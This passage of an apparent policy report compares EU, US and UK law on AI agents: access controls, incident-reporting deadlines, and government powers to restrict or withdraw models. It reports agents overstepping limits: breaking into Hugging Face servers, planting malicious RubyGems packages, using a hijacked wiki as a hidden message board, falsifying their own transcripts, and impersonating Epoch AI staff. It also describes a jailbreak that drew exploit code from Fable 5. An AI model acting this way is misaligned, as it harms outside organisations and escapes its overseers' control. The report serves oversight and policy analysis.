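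NIS2 and the AI Act complement each other fairly well. NIS2 covers all the agents that a regulated operator runs, including those that write code or answer email, but focuses on the security of systems. The AI Act covers only high-risk uses but protects the people they affect, even when the deployer is too small for NIS2. A firm of 20 accountants whose agent handles invoices probably has no duties under either law. Its main security obligation is to protect personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

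### American work on standards

In the United States, NIST and its AI centre, CAISI, have studied agent security more directly than European lawmakers have. In January 2026, four months before the attack on RubyGems, CAISI asked companies and researchers how to secure agents. Its questions covered attackers who hide instructions in material that an agent reads, and models that take harmful actions without an attacker, for example because they exploit flaws in how their goal was specified. In February, CAISI started an AI Agent Standards Initiative to encourage common technical standards, particularly industry-led ones.

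A separate NIST centre published a concept paper in February on how to identify agents and control what they are allowed to do. Many companies let an agent work through an employee's account because it is easy to set up. The agent then has all of that employee's permissions, and the logs can't show which of the two acted. Existing internet standards such as OAuth, which lets one program use another without a password, suggest a better arrangement:

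1. The company gives the agent its own identity.
2. An employee authorises it to do one task, such as reading maintenance records for a week.
3. The company's identity system issues a digital token that records the agent, the employee and the limits of the task, and soon expires.
4. The maintenance database checks the token before it answers, and logs both names.

An access token that works for only one task and expires quickly is less useful to someone who steals it. These limits would have helped in a case like Hugging Face, where agents obtained credentials and used them to gain further access. But they don't prevent an agent from misusing the permissions it has. If the agent is allowed to email suppliers and a malicious document tricks it into sending them false bank details, the email will still be sent because the token is valid.

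An agent that serves several people may also reveal information to someone who is not allowed to see it. Suppose a hospital's agent can read the whole staff database because the personnel department needs it to. A porter might ask for a surgeon's salary, and the agent could use its own permissions to fetch the figure. Computer scientists call this the "confused deputy" problem. The hospital can prevent it by making the database check the permissions of the person asking as well as those of the agent.

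NIST is also adapting its main catalogue of security controls to AI and plans versions for single agents and for groups of agents that work together. Groups need separate treatment because one agent may treat another's message as an instruction. In OpenAI's tests, a single word on a message board set off unauthorised activity in this way.

### What binds American operators

This NIST and CAISI work doesn't bind private companies by itself, but a contract, a regulator or another law can make it binding by referring to it. Federal agencies, however, must apply NIST's security controls to their information systems under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act and White House policy, so they have to limit, identify and log an agent much as they would other software. A White House memorandum of April 2025 also tells agencies to provide human oversight for "high-impact" AI, such as systems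 that affect people's safety or access to benefits, and to stop using systems that don't meet its minimum practices.

For private operators, the duties depend on the sector:

- Hospitals must protect electronic health records under the security rule of the health privacy law HIPAA. They have to analyse risks, give each user a unique identifier and record activity in systems that hold the records.
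- Banks must maintain an information security programme under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act and oversee their suppliers.
- Operators of the high-voltage electricity grid must follow mandatory standards on who can reach important systems.
- Water companies that serve more than 3,300 people must assess the risks to their computer systems and prepare an emergency plan, but they have no comparable federal security standard to meet.

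In the United States, these duties vary by sector. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems, then withdrew the instruction after several states and industry groups sued. An American water company could therefore list an agent that closes valves in its risk assessment and still legally leave it with far more access than it needs, while a grid operator that did the same would risk a penalty.

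### Technical advice on which the three agree

British advice on agents became more specific on 20 August, when the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim guidance in response to recent incidents. It plans to replace this with a formal version. Mascellino's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that the NCSC recommends sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls. The NCSC also wants organisations to monitor agents and keep the ability to shut them down, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026).

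The NCSC starts by asking how much autonomy an agent needs. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026), a consultant's summary, lists three levels: a human in the loop approves the agent's actions, a human on the loop supervises the agent as it acts and can intervene, and with a human out of the loop, the agent acts alone. The more freely an agent acts, the stronger the other controls have to be. The NCSC also advises organisations to give each agent its own identity and not to rely on the safety features built into the model.

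That last piece of advice is sound because, in tests, GPT-6 Astra behaved well in one scenario and attacked simulated outsiders in another. An operator can control what the agent's account can reach, even though it can't predict which kind of scenario its own work will resemble.

European technical advice is similar. In August 2025 the German and French cybersecurity agencies, BSI and ANSSI, published design principles for systems built on language models. They advise against trusting such systems blindly and recommend measures such as checking identities and permissions, isolating the system and monitoring it. In December 2025, American, British, German, Dutch and other agencies issued guidance on AI in industrial equipment, such as pumps and turbines. It calls for human oversight and ways to fail safely, and warns against letting language models make safety decisions. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber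 security* (2026) records a spring 2026 international warning about the risks of using agents.

The agencies therefore give operators much the same advice, although the legal force behind it varies:

| Advice | UK | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege: give an agent only the access its task needs | NCSC guidance; general duty on essential services | Express duty on banks and many digital companies; general access-control duty in other NIS2 sectors | Binding on federal agencies; related duties for hospitals and the grid |
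| Identity: give each agent its own account | NCSC guidance | Unique identities binding on banks and many digital companies, but not written for agents | NIST project; unique user identifiers binding on hospitals, but not written for agents |
| Logging: record what the agent does | NCSC guidance | Binding on banks and many digital companies; high-risk deployers from December 2027 | Binding on federal agencies, hospitals and the grid |
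| Human approval: have a person confirm important actions | NCSC guidance, depending on autonomy | Human oversight binding on high-risk deployers from December 2027, but not approval of each action | Human oversight binding on federal agencies for high-impact uses |

Approval has the weakest legal backing of the four, probably because it is the most expensive and the hardest to define. A sensible operator would reserve it for actions that are difficult to undo. The water company could let its agent order a replacement sensor without approval, since the company can return it, but require a person to approve cutting off a district's water. In an emergency, however, a burst main may flood a street while the agent waits for an answer. The company could let the agent close small valves immediately and fit a mechanical limit that prevents it from closing several large ones together.

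A company also has to prepare for shutting an agent down. If the engineers who used to read the pressure gauges have left, there may be nobody who can do the agent's job once it is switched off. The company would need to keep some of those skills and practise running the network without the agent. NIS2's business continuity duty supports such exercises, though an operator could easily write a continuity plan that assumes its agents will always be available.

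## Reporting and investigating incidents

A developer whose agent breaks into someone else's computers may have no legal duty to tell anyone. The EU has the only AI-specific reporting duty that might have covered the break-ins of 2026, and lawyers disagree about whether it did. California requires developers to report only much more serious incidents, New York will do the same from January 2027, and Britain has no such duty for developers. Older cybersecurity laws set shorter reporting deadlines, but mostly for the organisation that suffers the break-in.

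### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must record serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. They must report "without undue delay", but the text, reproduced in Prighter's *General-purpose AI models*, sets no deadline in days.

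The Act defines a serious incident by its results. Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A break-in that damages nothing is hard to fit into this list. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the think tank CEPA, points out that the guidelines are not binding and says that the definition arguably leaves out even the attack on Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report that attack, but that developers may not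 have to report future ones. The agents at Hugging Face took credentials and private code, so a regulator could at least argue that they harmed someone's property. That argument would be much weaker if an agent only looked around and took nothing.

### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

Companies that sign the Code of Practice accept fixed deadlines for their first report. As Samwald and colleagues drafted them, these run from the moment the company learns that its model was involved:

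| Result of the incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These deadlines come from the code, although some commentary, including BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, attributes them to the AI Act. A company that has not signed the code therefore only has to report "without undue delay", but the AI Office could use the code to judge what that means.

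The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The reports cover the chain of events, the harm, the model's part in it, the corrective measures and the root cause. Signatories must also look for incidents in news reports and research papers, and give users and outsiders a way to report them. The Commission published a reporting form on 4 November 2025, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing it is not an admission of wrongdoing.

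Under the code, a company doesn't have to report near misses separately. It mentions them only if it has found a pattern of them connected to a serious incident.

Article 73 will separately require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities instead of the AI Office, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains. From December 2027, providers will generally have 15 days to report an incident, or 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

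### Cybersecurity deadlines in the EU

Under the NIS2 Directive, an organisation in one of the 18 covered sectors must send its national authority or cyber response team an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning about the incident, and a final report within a month of that notification. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. This definition is broader than the AI Act's because it includes potential damage. Organisations can report near misses voluntarily.

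The Commission has set more precise tests for cloud providers and some other digital companies. One covers successful and "suspectedly malicious" unauthorised access that could severely disrupt operations. A company that finds an intruder on its servers will usually suspect malice, because it cannot know that the intruder is an AI agent being tested.

The Cyber Resilience Act added another set of deadlines on 11 September 2026. Makers of software and connected devices must report any flaw in their products that an attacker is actively exploiting, and any severe incident that affects a product's security. They too have 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a notification. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available or, for a severe incident, a month after the notification. The act defines exploitation as the work of a "malicious actor", and a lawyer could argue that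 an agent acting without orders isn't one. But a manufacturer rarely knows within 24 hours who attacked its product, so reporting anyway would be wise.

### The missing RubyGems report

OpenAI confirmed by 12 September that its agents were responsible for the flood of malicious packages at RubyGems in May. A Commission spokesperson cited by Euractiv on 18 September said that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. OpenAI said it had been unable to confirm that its agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

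Soares writes that the AI Act required a report. The spokesperson is not reported to have said this, and Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported. The agents had disrupted a public service for four days, and the outside researchers said they had also tried to steal access keys, which sounds like a serious cybersecurity breach. However, nobody was hurt, the data the agents collected was already public, and it is uncertain whether they stole the keys. OpenAI could also argue that the Act did not cover agents in training.

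If the incident was a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI missed the deadline. The company knew about its agents' involvement by 12 September, so its first report was due by 17 September, the day before Euractiv's article. If the 15-day deadline for serious harm to property applied, OpenAI had until 27 September. Both deadlines would be earlier if the company had known before the researchers went public. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison writes that either OpenAI could not find the attack in its own logs, even after Hugging Face, or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems. Failing to find the attack would not breach the code's deadline, but it would suggest poor monitoring.

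OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. It is less clear whether it reported a third incident, in which its agents used a dormant German wiki as a message board for about two months. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed in early September that a report on the wiki had arrived but would not say when. Later that month, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Regnier's on-the-record confirmation is stronger evidence, but if OpenAI sent the report only after the story broke, it was hardly prompt.

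OpenAI said in its defence that AI developers "do not yet have a clear standard for how to report misalignment", which means a model pursuing something its developer did not intend (quoted in Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*, 2026). This defence is partly true, because the code's deadlines depend on breaches and harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category well. On 16 September the company announced an internal framework for faster reporting and disclosed further cases.

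In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after finding the documents they had handed over voluntarily insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission's requests to leading developers ask, among other things, whether models run in environments that they cannot break out of. The investigation concerns the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's break-ins at three organisations. By early December the Commission had not announced any finding about the missing RubyGems report.

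Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, revealed both the wiki and the RubyGems incidents. A duty to report is of little use if the company does not notice what its agents have done, or can keep quiet about it until someone else finds out.

### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer, including those with little revenue, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law, as published by Counsel Stack, covers four kinds of event:

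1. someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
2. a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
3. the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be very short. It gives the date, a plain description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also report incidents.

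On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told state lawmakers at a hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, found it unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

Snow's conclusion is easy to defend for the first three categories, since the attack injured nobody and was far from a catastrophe. The fourth is less clear, because agents falsified entries in their own transcripts and used a message board that their developer had tried to shut down. The law excludes deception only during an evaluation designed to bring it out, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. A regulator would still have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The developer makes this judgement first,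 because the state normally learns of an internal incident only if the company reports it or makes it public.

Californians will not see most of the information in these reports. According to CalMatters (2025), the reports are exempt from public records requests and go to state lawmakers and the governor, sometimes with trade secrets removed. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary.

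New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter deadline of 72 hours from 1 January 2027, when an Illinois law, SB 315, introduces the same limit. Under the New York law, developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. But both laws define a reportable incident essentially as California's does. Fischer and Presta conclude that no agent's escape so far has clearly met that definition, so the shorter deadline would have made no difference in 2026.

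### No federal duty for developers

No federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its agent has broken into someone else's system. The closest is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which would require operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, but only once the government has completed the detailed rules. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) noted that the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled. The completed rules would apply to those operators, not to a developer whose agent attacked them.

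In the United States, listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. A short break-in at another firm would rarely be material to a company the size of Google. State laws also require notice when personal information leaks.

The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill in Congress, would introduce federal incident reporting and override state reporting rules, including those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post warns that if a court struck down the federal duties, the part that overrides state law could survive, leaving a gap. California's Office of Emergency Services can already accept compliance with a suitable federal reporting standard in place of a state report, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

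### British plans for near misses and a response team

In the UK, whether a company must report an agent's mistake depends on what the mistake affected. Operators of essential services must tell their regulator within 72 hours about an incident that significantly disrupts the service. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced, would also require an initial notice within 24 hours and cover incidents that could have had a significant impact. Any organisation that leaks personal data in a way that puts people at risk must tell the Information Commissioner's Office within 72 hours. If a developer's agent breaks into a shop's server but takes no personal data, the developer does not have to report it to anyone.

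In 2024 Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, urged the government to build the capacity to monitor and investigate AI incidents, possibly with a pilot database. The Commons business committee has now included the lack of a reporting duty among the ten gaps it identified.

The government's own plans for near-miss reporting began with operators and would use the Bill's wider regime. The Cabinet Office says officials will work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators. A hospital might therefore have to report that its agent nearly deleted patient records, while the company that built the model could leave a similar failure in its own tests unreported.

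The government is also preparing to respond to serious incidents. Narayan told Parliament in October that officials were working on the plans with the National Cyber Security Centre, the culture department and AISI. When agents cause serious harm, the government wants to be able to find out quickly what went wrong, contain it and support those affected. The Cabinet Office wants a separate capability because it thinks an incident involving agents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

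That concern is sensible, since the agents at Hugging Face got into 41 servers in about two days. But a response team can only act on incidents it knows about. In the Medicare case, OpenAI gave its warning almost three months after the breach, when there was nothing left to contain. Without a requirement for developers to report incidents, a British team could easily learn of a breach too late as well.

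### One break-in and its deadlines

Suppose a large American developer that has signed the EU's code is testing an agent based on a new version of a model it already sells in Europe. On day 0 the agent breaks into a cloud hosting company in Lyon through an unknown flaw in a commercial program. It reads some settings, but no personal data, and leaves without doing lasting damage. The developer notices on day 3, tells the hosting company on day 4 and closes the case on day 10.

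| Law | Who reports | When | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Developer | First report by day 8, final report by day 70 | The break-in is a serious cybersecurity breach, and the Act covers a model in testing |
| NIS2 | Hosting company | Day 5, day 7 and about day 37 | The access could have caused severe disruption or considerable damage |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Maker of the flawed program | 24 and 72 hours after it learns of the attack, then 14 days after a fix | The agent counts as a malicious actor |
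| California | Nobody | No report | No injury or catastrophic risk |
| New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | Nobody | No report | Essentially the same definition as California's |
| US federal law | Nobody | No report | No general duty |
| UK, if the hosting company were in Leeds | Nobody | No report | No significant disruption and no personal data |

The developer chose to tell the hosting company, though none of the AI laws in the table required it to. If the developer had kept quiet, the NIS2 deadlines might never have started, because they depend on when the victim finds out. A duty to warn the victim would be simple to write and would probably do more immediate good than a report to a regulator, because the victim can change its passwords on day 4.

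If the hosting company's defences had stopped the agent at the last moment, no law in the table would have required the developer to report it.

### Why near misses are hard to define

Researchers often divide incidents into events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses this distinction and notes that experts had not agreed on a definition of an AI incident by July 2025. The break-in at Lyon was a near miss under this distinction, as were several of the incidents of 2026. Laws that require reports only after serious harm exclude near misses, from which developers could learn without anyone being harmed.

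Zaheed Kara's September 2026 policy brief for GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Kara also suggests pilot schemes that protect companies from some penalties if they report early and candidly.

The number of reports would be a problem. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites one count that puts incidents across the leading developers in the tens of thousands. Fortune (2026) reported that in the summer the AI Office was hiring 38 more people for enforcement. If 30,000 reports arrived in a year and each took an hour to read, those 38 people would each spend about 790 hours reading them, close to half of their working time. A workable rule would require individual reports when an agent reaches a system outside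 the company, or is stopped just short of it, and monthly totals for all other incidents.

Some organisations already publish reports of their near misses. In October the testing firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of the research organisation Epoch AI, tried to break into its database and impersonated its staff. When Trajectory Labs redirected them to a copy of the site, they worked out what had happened and twice returned to the real one. Both organisations published accounts on the same day. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes the case and argues that each had a strong reason to be open because it knew the other would publish. That pressure is missing when the victim doesn't know who attacked it, as happened at RubyGems.

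### Who investigates afterwards

A company can investigate its own incident faster and in more detail than anyone else, because it has the logs, the model and the staff. It also decides what the public learns. In the wiki case, employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

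METR's inquiry at OpenAI gave outsiders a rare view of agents' reasoning, but it covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. It did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, and the investigators agreed not to examine how far the company's security had failed or how well it had responded, Mission Local reports. It also left out a break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after 13 July. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the inquiry to a plane crash investigation in which the wreckage had already been destroyed. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR have to stay on good enough terms with a company to keep their access. These are fair criticisms of the conditions of the inquiry, but they do not undermine its findings about the agents' behaviour.

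State attorneys general can obtain evidence that METR could not. In August, 15 of them asked OpenAI to preserve its records about Hugging Face. Alabama then issued a subpoena, a legally enforceable demand for evidence, for all potentially relevant documents. Dempsey reports that California issued one covering several incidents on 30 September. Internal messages could show what managers knew in May and June, when the test continued after staff had noticed the message board. Members of Congress have had less success with letters. Representative Pat Ryan says OpenAI refused to answer when he and a colleague asked whether it knew of any similar cases.

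The table compares what each investigator can see.

| Investigator | Can see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Its own logs, models and staff | Decides what to publish about itself |
| METR and Redwood Research | Agents' transcripts from an agreed period | The company sets the scope |
| Nightingale Collective | Public traces, such as package names and wiki edits | No access to internal records |
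| State attorneys general | Any relevant records they can legally demand | Look for breaches of law; findings may stay secret until a lawsuit |
| AI Office | Documents, staff interviews and the model itself | Needs the Act to cover the model |
| British expert reviews (planned) | Depends on regulations that ministers have yet to write | No powers yet |

On paper, the AI Office has the best combination of powers, because it can interview a company's staff as well as demand documents and test the model. But as Kara points out, the Act does not require an independent investigation after an incident, or require the developer to share what it learns with competitors.

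The planned British reviews could fill that gap if they worked like air accident investigations, which establish causes and leave blame to the courts. Engineers speak more freely to an investigator who isn't trying to fine their employer. The reviewers would need a legal right to the evidence, and developers would need to preserve it. Kara recommends that governments specify which data developers must keep and require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its owner. At RubyGems, the researchers had to rely on the "oai" that agents had put in their package names.

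## Powers to restrict or stop a model

The European Commission has an explicit legal power to take a general-purpose AI model off the market, but had not publicly used it by early December 2026. The United States has no law specifically for this, but in June its government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The United Kingdom has no general power to stop a model. A developer can usually stop its own model faster than any official could, because it operates the computers that run the model.

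### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

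At 5:21 pm that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement also covered its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

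The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used one to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the government has not published an evaluation to compare them with.

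A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand (S&P Global, 2026).

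Lutnick lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June he let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter for Fable 5 that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

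Anthropic also promised to expand the government's early access to its most capable future models and their safeguards, to provide staff to work alongside official testers, and to supply computing power for government research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but the rest went further than the June executive order, which only invites developers to share models before release.

### Is using a model an export?

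Lutnick sent an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies about specific Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

The letter's legality depends on three claims:

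1. An AI model is a "technology" that the export rules cover.
2. Letting foreigners use it over the internet counts as exporting it.
3. The risk justifies a restriction on every foreigner in the world.

The claim about internet use looks weakest. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights or source code. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department lacks that power today.

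The government could reply that using a model can reveal its technology, because a foreign laboratory can ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. When a company gives a foreigner in the United States a finished program in machine-readable form, the rules do not treat this as an export, even though an expert could partly reconstruct the source code from the program.

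The other two claims have problems too. The rules define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not name any such item. One of the two provisions he cited concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the order applied equally to Canadian civilians. The other provision fits the case better because it allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

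Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the government's authority plausible. Under one of his theories, a model's individual answers could be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build a restricted product. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular answers. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Rozenshtein's broader criticism is that the government has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent framework for using it.

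No court has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Future challengers would mainly be limited to claiming that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, because Congress has exempted export controls from the ordinary court review of agencies' decisions.

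Checks inside the government were also limited. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said they did not have to approve an is-informed letter. In a letter of 18 June published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked who in the administration could decide to restore access.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, each of which the government had approved. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing officials the model for a month. It had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer. Sam Altman had discussed the model with Lutnick two days before the launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration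 asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the limit as a short-term step the company took at the government's request. OpenAI objected to making the process permanent because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

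The restriction covered customers and did not affect OpenAI's own tests. On the day of that report, the company's test agents, some running on GPT-5.6 Sol, opened the message board they used to organise the attack on Hugging Face. Officials had spent almost two weeks controlling who could use GPT-5.6 outside the company, but OpenAI's internal tests were the more immediate danger.

### A licensing system in all but name?

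In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner, who heads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these events amount to such a system. No single step created the system, he writes, but the government now determines what standards the most powerful models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can use them. He infers that OpenAI accepted its limit partly because it had seen what happened to Anthropic, and that the export controls are an implicit threat to every later model.

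People with different politics have reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the June executive order was always going to produce an involuntary approval system. According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprinted CNBC report, the administration began deciding in July which organisations could have early access to the latest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves.

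The administration denies that it licenses models. The June order expressly rules out a licensing requirement, and a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. Just Security notes that the order could not have created such a requirement without a law authorizing it.

In an ordinary licensing system, a developer applies for permission, officials judge the application by known criteria, and release without permission is illegal. Anthropic needed a licence for 18 days, at least for foreign users. OpenAI did not need one and could lawfully have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. But Kessler warned at the House hearing that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers that stay outside the June order's process. After the licence requirement on Anthropic, a sensible company would treat a request from the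 same department almost as an instruction.

Conner's description therefore fits June and July well. It is harder to judge whether it still fits in December, because the framework is secret and the letter to Anthropic is the only publicly known order of its kind. Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which it had been fighting since February over military use of the company's models. The request to OpenAI makes punishment less likely to be the whole explanation.

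A formal licensing system might treat developers better, since it could give them published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe models and, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), asks for a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. He describes two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts.

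The US government also lacks milder measures. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the government needs remedies proportionate to the problems it finds. With Fable 5, for example, officials could have given Anthropic a week to block the reported technique and left the model running for uninvolved users.

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act lets state officials order a model off the market. New York's legislature originally voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended act omits the ban.

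### Restriction, withdrawal and recall in the EU

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to:

- comply with its basic duties, such as documentation
- reduce a systemic risk, if an official evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern"
- restrict the model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it

The Act calls these "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. A restriction might limit a model to certain customers. Withdrawal stops further supply, and recall also covers customers who already have the model. For a model that people use over the internet, withdrawal and recall would usually have the same result, because the provider would cut off access.

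A typical case would probably go through these steps:

1. The AI Office demands information and, if necessary, evaluates the model.
2. It may hold a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer to reduce the risk. The Commission can make such an offer binding and close the case.
3. Otherwise, the Commission explains its grounds and gives the provider at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent.
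4. The Commission issues its request. The provider can challenge it in the EU's courts but normally has to comply in the meantime.

The Act requires an evaluation before the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk, but not before it can ask the provider to withdraw the model. A request for withdrawal only has to be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would still be wise to evaluate the model first, because a court would want to see evidence.

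Anthropic had none of these protections on 12 June. Their disadvantage is that they slow the Commission down. In a case as fast as the Hugging Face attack, the normal ten working days for a reply would have been far too long, so the Commission would have had to rely on the exception for urgent cases.

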